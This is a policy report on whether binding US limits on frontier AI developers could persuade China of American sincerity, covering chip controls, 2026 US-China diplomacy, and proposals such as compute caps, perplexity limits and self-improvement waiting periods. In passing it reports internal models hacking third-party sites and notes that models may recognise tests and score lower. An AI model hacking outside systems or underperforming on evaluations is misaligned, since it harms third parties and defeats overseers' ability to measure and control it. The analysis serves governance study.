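# Binding limits on US frontier AI developers as a signal of sincerity toward China

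## What binding limits are meant to prove to China

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Many people who work on these models fear that humans could lose control of them. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international "pacing". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, and the term came into wide use in mid-2026.

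Chinese officials and commentators often see American warnings about the dangers of frontier AI as another attempt to hold China back. One proposed response is for the United States to limit its own developers by law before it asks anything of China, or to promise to do so if China follows. The reasoning is that a government that had made up the danger would be unlikely to restrict its own best companies because of it. How much Beijing should conclude from such a step depends on what exactly it doubts.

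### Where the suspicion comes from

Most of the history concerns chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the advanced processors used to train and run large models, and of the equipment for making them. These export controls also applied outside the United States and came to involve Japan and the Netherlands. A 2023 rule changed the performance thresholds and covered more chips. A 2024 rule added Chinese firms from across the semiconductor supply chain to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that American firms may not freely supply. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 aimed to stop Chinese firms from getting the same hardware through other countries. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that May, but in April it had already banned exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the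 earlier rules. An observer in Beijing might understandably think that the United States was setting its thresholds according to China's progress rather than a fixed idea of danger.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, traces how arguments about AI safety became tied to chip controls on China. Safety researchers had proposed "compute governance", the idea that controlling hardware allows control over how AI develops, as a guard against misuse by anybody. Around 2021 and 2022, the concern narrowed to China. The essay's main example is Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in 2017 that a US-China race could produce "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By March 2025, the company was urging the White House science office both to test models for national security risks and to keep strict chip controls on China. The essay is a polemic against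 the controls, and its account of who persuaded whom is open to dispute, but it is a matter of public record that some of the Americans who warned most loudly about AI also wanted China to have fewer chips.

The controls have since loosened in places and tightened in others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best AI chip Chinese buyers could get under licence in November 2026 was Nvidia's second-tier H200 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week, the Commerce Department placed new restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

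Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster China Central Television, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Its conditions for talks included proof that any rules would bind American companies equally, which is one reason the idea of limiting those companies first has attracted attention.

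Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats from AI as American fearmongering, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), but they also write loss of control into their own policy documents. Their dismissals therefore don't show that Beijing thinks AI is safe, since an official can worry about runaway AI and also distrust the Americans who talk about it. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements of concern. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns on the dangers of superhuman AI. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In September China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI described a trend towards AI that improves itself, and listed deception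 and disobedience among the risks of models. MIRI was looking for encouraging quotations, and a speech is a weak commitment. Still, the standards document is a technical text written largely for Chinese industry, so it is unlikely to have been written to flatter foreigners.

### Kinds of restraint

Two distinctions matter for the rest of the subject, and people often blur them.

Unilateral restraint is a limit that a country adopts regardless of what its rival does. Conditional restraint takes effect, or continues, only if the rival adopts a matching limit, so it depends heavily on verification, which is how each side checks that the other is complying.

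The other distinction is between voluntary and binding limits. A developer can drop a voluntary limit whenever it wants. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. Both paused training on new models and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, the Center for American Progress reported. No outsider decided when the pauses should end. A developer cannot drop a binding limit at will, because it is set by a law, licence or enforceable contract. An Illinois statute that requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028 is binding, though an audit does not necessarily slow development. Binding limits are not necessarily permanent either, since legislators can repeal laws.

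Proposed limits take a few forms. A compute cap limits the computation used to train or run a model, usually counted in operations. A capability cap limits what a model may be able to do, as measured by agreed tests. An if-then requirement says that developers must stop work once a model reaches a specified danger level, unless a specified safeguard is in place.

The case for preferring a law to a speech rests on the idea of a costly signal, an act that an insincere party would lose too much by imitating. A used-car seller who signs a promise to pay for repairs over the next two years takes a risk that the owner of a bad car would avoid, so the buyer learns more from the signature than from a claim that the engine is sound. A binding limit on American developers would work in the same way, provided that a government which privately thought the danger was invented would refuse to accept the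 lost revenue and smaller lead. A costly policy does not show sincerity if an insincere government would adopt it too. The chip controls have cost American chip makers a great deal, but a government that cared only about holding China back would also accept that loss, so Beijing can't tell from the controls whether Washington fears AI.

### Two messages, and why Beijing might believe only one

By binding its own developers, Washington could be trying to convince Beijing that it believes the risk from frontier AI is real. It could also be trying to show that it does not aim to contain China. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other.

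A US government could consistently fear losing control of AI and want to stay ahead of China. It would limit its own companies because a runaway model built in California would endanger Americans first, and it would keep withholding advanced chips from China because it wanted to face the danger from a position of strength. A Chinese analyst watching this would have decent grounds for thinking the Americans were frightened of AI, but none for thinking they had given up on containment.

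Bessent's remarks after the November summit had some of this mixture, though they were about military AI, not limits on companies. In one interview, he praised an understanding with China on keeping humans in military decisions, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and promised that proper chip restrictions would be in place.

Conversely, Washington might license better chips to China because Nvidia wanted the sales. This would be some evidence that the US was not trying to contain China, but Beijing would learn nothing from it about how seriously Americans took the risk.

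A limit could even deepen the suspicion, depending on its design. If both countries agree to slow down by the same proportion, whoever is behind stays behind, and a Chinese reader may well see this as another form of containment. A fixed ceiling on capability would let the follower catch up while the leader waits. Two proposals that seem equally sincere about risk may therefore give China different impressions of whether the US accepts its rise.

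Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, draws a similar line on talks between the two governments. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argued that dialogue can build confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology and its risks. He expressly excludes confidence in its intentions, because he thinks trust is unrealistic at present and also unnecessary. He would walk away from any talks in which China offered more safety in exchange for looser chip controls, and Thorbecke likewise wants safety kept out of the wider economic contest. That may well be the best way to get an honest conversation about risk, but the conversation can then do little to settle Chinese doubts about containment, because it leaves out the chip controls, which are the main evidence for those doubts.

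How much this matters depends on what Beijing wants from an American limit. The Center for American Progress suggested that the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrollable model from a hurried American company more than one from a Chinese company, which the party believes it controls. If so, China would gain from American restraint even if containment stayed fully in force. This is the think tank's guess, however, and it cites no Chinese official who has said so.

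### The diplomacy of 2026

The US and China had little official contact on AI before 2026. The two governments held one dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached to that date. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Judging by Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China had treated them largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the US had approached them as specialised work on security and risk.

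President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry discussed AI at a news briefing on 19 May, and *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. The leaders also discussed guardrails but signed nothing on them (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

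The year's clearest written result came from Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, after which both governments published lists of what they had agreed. Under the seventh point of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two sides set up a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

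The White House text closely matches this. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news article, quotes both passages. The Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list records no such agreement. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. Neither passage places any limit on developers in either country.

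The November meeting took place in Shenzhen on the 19th, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and produced less in writing. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, as Thorbecke noted. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, described him in its headline as opposing global rules. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI.

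Xinhua's account does not mention the guardrails, the military understanding, or the AI Dialogue that the September text had scheduled for that month. Officials sometimes leave leaders' agreements out of press releases, so the omission does not show that Trump or Bessent was wrong. But it leaves Beijing free to deny having promised anything, and it gives neither side a text against which to check the other's conduct. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

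So far the two governments have agreed in writing to talk and to warn each other, but they have not settled what either should require of its own companies. Some Americans want to bind American developers first and let China judge the result. Others would slow down only together with China. Anthropic, for instance, has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Opponents want no binding limits, for the reason Bessent gave in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Some people in China believe American restraint would prove very little.

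## The limits proposed for American developers and their legal force

No American law, federal or state, caps the computation a frontier developer may use or the capability its models may reach. State laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. The federal government has held back particular models under unpublished rules, and the companies have made promises they could drop at any time. The proposed limits go much further, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals in November 2026.

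How much any of these limits could prove to Beijing depends partly on details such as what the limit measures and how easily a company could evade it.

### Compute caps

A compute cap is the simplest limit to write down. Training a large language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word fragment) of training text. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A cap of 10²⁶ would allow that training run but forbid one that needs twice as many operations. The developer can calculate the total before training starts, and must shrink or abandon the run if the total exceeds the cap. MIRI's draft agreement between the US and China relies on thresholds of this kind.

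A cap on training computation assumes that models become more capable through more computation in training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that laws around the world were based on this assumption just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Gains from larger training runs have picked up again since then, but a developer could still use those other methods to get around a cap. It could also look for better algorithms, which produce a stronger model from the same number of operations, or train a new model on the outputs of an old one.

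Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable, instead of the total it uses. They write for the AI Futures Project, an American group that forecasts AI progress. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips and convert the hours into a common unit, since an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. It would then sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable and publish the shares, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers. They suggest a ceiling of 15 per cent for capabilities research, with the freed chips going to customers or safety work. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence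 explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, by a year if it began in January 2027.

This cap would apply at all times, without a trigger. A company could evade it by hiding chips from the auditor or mislabeling capabilities work. Larsen and Dean count any job with some benefit to capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, but they admit they can't define the category crisply. The company would also keep its chips, so it could switch them back to capabilities research on the day the cap ended.

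### Capability caps and if-then requirements

A capability cap limits what a model can do. Evaluators give the model agreed tests, for instance of how well it can break into a computer network, and if it scores above the ceiling, the developer must stop training it or keep it out of use. This measures danger more directly than counting the operations used in training. It would restrict a model that can hack a power station even if training it took relatively little computation.

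The weak point of a limit based on capability tests is that a model may do worse in a test than in use, either because the evaluators did not find the right way to draw out its abilities or because it recognised the test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects future models to be more aware of being tested. A developer that wants a low score has little reason to look hard for abilities its evaluators missed.

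Under an if-then requirement, the developer can exceed the ceiling once it has a specified safeguard. Usually it would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to train further or to use. The developer has an obvious interest in making this argument favorable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge this kind of rule easier to game than one based on a concrete number.

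If-then requirements may also place no real burden on companies for a long time, either because no model reaches the threshold or because the safeguard is easy to provide. That probably makes them easier for companies to accept, but it also makes them weaker evidence of sincerity until a company has to stop.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a particular number on which to base common limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To get the score, evaluators take the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next, find its logarithm, average over all N tokens in the passage and reverse the sign:

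log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69, so it is as unsure as somebody choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" because they measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

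OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), by researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

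Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. At the recent rate, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would take about eight months. He wants developers to commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they have reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The milestone could be, for example, a successor to current tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and further limits would follow the first.

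Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's own pause in training and testing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

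Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. The LessWrong contributor Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a per-token perplexity of 4 and the second has 2. Larsen, Lifland and Westover do not think this matters much, since a competent outsider could build a shared dataset and a fair way of scoring it.

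Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He released Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he objected to basing a limit on loss alone because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic thinks a cap on pretraining could backfire in two ways. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

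OpenAI's history supports Kaplan on reinforcement learning. Lorica compares the company's GPT-4o and o3 models, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart. A perplexity limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved between 2023 and late 2025.

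In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. He found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, still improved at the same perplexity, 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading American models, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, particularly if a cap left companies with no other way to improve their models.

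A company could also game the perplexity score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones without reading the company's training code and data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable outsider judged compliance. They would also limit the discovery of better algorithms, so that a company couldn't store up improvements during the pause and use them all at once when it ended.

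### Speed limits on AI that builds its successors

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies have done this in small ways for years, for example by having models write code that filters training data. The worry is that a future model could design and train its successor, which would then do the same, without any person understanding the process.

In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before a developer could use a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" than its predecessors to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait would last 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. An inspector would have to measure what the company's own staff and software do with the new model.

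That is difficult to see from outside. A developer could release a series of small improvements, none of them "significantly" better than the one before, or label capabilities work as safety work. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, even on the generous assumption that it would apply to every incremental improvement. He likes the method but wants a longer wait.

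Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes some of the information an inspector would need. The company has begun to publish figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

### Release licensing and outside audits

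Under release licensing, a developer must get approval before it sells or publishes a model. The licensing body reviews test results and can refuse, delay or attach conditions. Drug regulators work similarly, but a drug company can't do much with an unapproved drug, whereas an AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research. The models that hacked outside sites in July 2026 were internal, so a licence that applied only to release would not have covered them.

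An audit checks whether a company does what it says. Audits may take place on a regular schedule, as in Illinois, or auditors may be permanently on site. The developer must give them access to its records and may have to fix the problems they find. Companies can weaken an audit by choosing a friendly auditor, narrowing its scope or withholding documents.

Anthropic has invited in outside evaluators and compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison because the evaluators, unlike bank supervisors, can't call on serious government penalties. This seems right, though evaluators with good access could still tell the public about a problem. That may deter a company, but the company keeps the final decision.

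Even mandatory audits need people and methods that may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar criticism of a federal framework that OpenAI had published in June. It argued that the framework reads as a list of obligations, but that duties such as evaluating severe risks and issuing comparable transparency reports depend on earlier steps that OpenAI had not set out.

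### Amodei's five principles and Anthropic's own steps

Amodei's position has hardened over the year. In June, around the time of his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and said that tougher rules might be necessary later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he set out a three-step plan that included coordination with China. By 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was ready to outline a federal law around five principles:

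1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a frontier model's risks each time it began to train one or use one internally. It would disclose serious incidents to the public and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test models for risks from biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, among others. The government could block releases, training runs and internal use, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
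3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would judge whether a company's safety practices were adequate and worked as the company described.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** This is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing.** The law would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model that reached one unless safety and security had improved to match.

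The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The pacing principle is an if-then requirement, and Lifland would prefer a cap on the computation used for AI research. He supports the government's power to block models but expects bitter disputes over how the government uses it, because risk assessment is still crude.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than Congress in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Companies would remain liable in court for harm they caused through lack of reasonable care, even if they had complied with every AI regulation.

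Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei would combine domestic rules with strong export controls, a block on Chinese firms' remote use of data centres, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. He opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Such a law could persuade Beijing that Americans take the risk seriously, but it would also confirm that they want to hold China back.

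Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, gives a fairly full list:

- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Safety and security work can go ahead.
- It put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, so as to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Forecasters expect the delay itself to make very little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive.
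- It stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens who had already moved.
- It restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and the 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he wants in law. A six-week delay matters in a market where, by his account, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. This suggests that investors did not expect much harm from the delay, though one morning's trading proves little about the long-run cost. Karpf had already complained in September that Amodei was not worried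 enough to postpone the company's stock market flotation.

### What binds developers now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, report on each new frontier model before release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The 10²⁶ threshold determines which developers the law covers and does not cap how much computation they may use in training. SB 53 makes a company's published plan legally binding, but the company writes the plan and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

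New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Under the version that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on in December 2025, it takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawfare reports that this law and SB 53 share a $500 million revenue threshold, and that startups dispute whether it spares smaller firms the costs of compliance. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, and its audits begin a year later.

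Congress could override all of these state laws, which is called federal preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In November 2026, Amodei described federal preemption as still hotly debated.

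Stanton reported that federal legislation on AI safety had largely stalled by then. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto it and doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful about Republican support. The three bills that Amodei endorsed by name in his November essay, the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts, would control chips and chip-making equipment, not American models.

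The executive branch has done more than Congress, though mostly out of public view. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. The administration has not published the framework, and campaigners have sued for its release. The Center for American Progress describes the result as a secret, de facto licensing system. The government applied export controls to Anthropic's release of its Mythos and Fable models, taking them off the market for weeks. It also got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

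These restrictions had force, and they applied to American companies. The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so Chinese models face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do, according to the think tank. But the rules are not public, and the government could apply them differently to the next model, so they are weak evidence of a settled American policy. They also restrict only release, and development of new models continues.

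The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public but has no legal force. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only a start.

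In the table, "penalty" means what happens to a company that breaks the limit.

| Limit and status | Who is bound | Trigger | Penalty | Who can repeal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developers that train above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Training or releasing a frontier model; a safety incident | Up to $1 million per violation | California's legislature; Congress could override it |
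| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers above $500 million in revenue | Developing a frontier model; a safety incident | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | New York's legislature; Congress could override it |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The calendar: audits from January 2028 | Breach of state law | Illinois's legislature; Congress could override it |
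| Framework under the June 2026 order, in use | Formally nobody, since it is voluntary | Unpublished | None published | The president |
| Export controls on model releases, used in 2026 | The company that the government names | A government decision about a particular model | Civil or criminal penalties under export law | The executive branch |
| White House Accord, signed September 2026 | Its six signatories, morally | None in law | None in law | Any signatory can walk away |
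| Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay, under way | Anthropic | A new frontier model; the next pretraining run | None | Anthropic |
| Amodei's five principles, proposed | Companies at or near the frontier | Training, internal use or release; capability thresholds | The government could block the model; no fines specified | Congress, if it enacted them |
| OpenAI's perplexity limit, proposed | Developers that sign up | A score not yet chosen | None specified | The developers |
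| Larsen and Dean's compute cap, proposed | Companies that adopt it, or all that a law covers | More than 15 per cent of computation spent on capabilities research | None unless a law adds one | The companies, or Congress if it enacted the cap |

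## The case for binding American developers first

Many Americans want their government to restrict AI companies, but hardly any say their main reason is to convince China that the US is sincere. Of seven works that argue for some kind of American restraint, none supports binding limits on developers chiefly as a signal to Beijing. Three support binding rules mainly for safety at home: Amodei's November essay, Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* and Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*. The last two propose requiring safety tests for all models on the American market, including Chinese ones.

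Another three discuss American restraint as a message to Beijing, but not in the form of binding limits on developers. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) want Washington to show that it is not racing recklessly, for example by paying to fix security flaws in open-source software. The Center for American Progress suggests that the government's secret licensing of American models shows a willingness to act, which may help start talks. The remaining work, the blog essay *America First*, discusses whether the US could slow AI worldwide on its own, given how much Chinese companies learn from American models.

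Even supporters of a pause often want a mutual one. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, the supporter repeatedly says that he wants a deal with China and doesn't think a unilateral pause would work. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei also rejected a US-only pause on 6 December, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The full argument for going first therefore has to be pieced together from people who each accept part of it.

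### Why American limits might persuade Beijing

A rule that costs American companies money is hard to describe as a weapon against China. Unlike chip controls, which hurt Chinese buyers, a US ceiling on capabilities research would hurt OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and leave DeepSeek free to continue.

Chinese state media have asked for something like this. The Center for American Progress quotes a China Central Television post from before the September talks arguing that Washington should investigate its own companies and put them through outside audits before it asked China to restrict models. The post also called for the two sides to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition. A binding American limit would help draw that distinction. If Congress barred American companies from training a model with some dangerous ability until they had a specified safeguard,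 it would be treating that ability as a threat even in American hands.

The think tank believes the US has already mostly met the demand, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the July hack and Illinois will require audits. This seems generous, because the investigations concern one incident, the audits are more than a year away, and the federal framework is still secret. An official in Beijing would not yet find much proof that American rules bind American companies.

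China may also benefit from American restraint. The Center for American Progress sees staying in power as the Communist Party's main interest, and a rogue model that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. If the party does fear American models more than Chinese ones, a limit on American developers would reduce a danger that the party can't control. But the limit would have to cover training and internal use as well as release.

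Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks the US can influence China by honestly showing what it has observed and what it is doing in response. She calls the attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of AI could look like. The Center for American Progress wants American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on that attack and take questions. If the US then set binding limits on its own developers, Chinese engineers could at least examine the reason for them.

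### Moving first without trust

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, Washington may lose an important strategic advantage. Beijing faces the same risk if it restrains its companies while American ones continue in secret. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, concludes that the two countries should agree in advance on warning signs that would make both slow down.

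Her argument is a serious objection to going first. The usual reply is that waiting does nothing to build the missing confidence, so one side has to take a step whose failure it can withstand. Waiting also does harm at home. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), talk of an arms race with China has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation, and even those who favour some rules insist that the rules must not slow American companies. A government that thinks this way will always have a reason to put off its own limits.

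Sheehan avoids the problem with a more modest proposal, in which each country reduces the risks from its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. He treats binding agreements as a bonus, and he thinks safety work done as a half-hearted concession to a foreign government will fail. On this view, the US can regulate its companies without a Chinese promise, but it shouldn't do so just to get one.

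*America First* offers another reason to act alone. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models, then slower American releases would slow both countries without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each Chinese model's ability comes from American ones. But if it is true, the limit would be a worse signal, because a Chinese analyst could reasonably call it containment. The essay notes that American companies might keep their lead under such a policy, and could keep progressing internally while they released less.

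### Osgood's graduated reciprocation

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a method for rivals in this position during the nuclear arms race. He called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, and described it in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his rules, and Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) gives a simpler account. In outline:

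1. One side picks a concession that is small enough to leave it safe if the rival gives nothing, but large enough that the rival can't easily dismiss it.
2. It announces the concession before carrying it out, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to respond in some form.
3. It keeps the concession going for a considerable time, even if the rival doesn't respond at once or the two sides quarrel about something else.
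4. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the first side takes a larger one, and so on. If not, it can go back to where it started at little cost.

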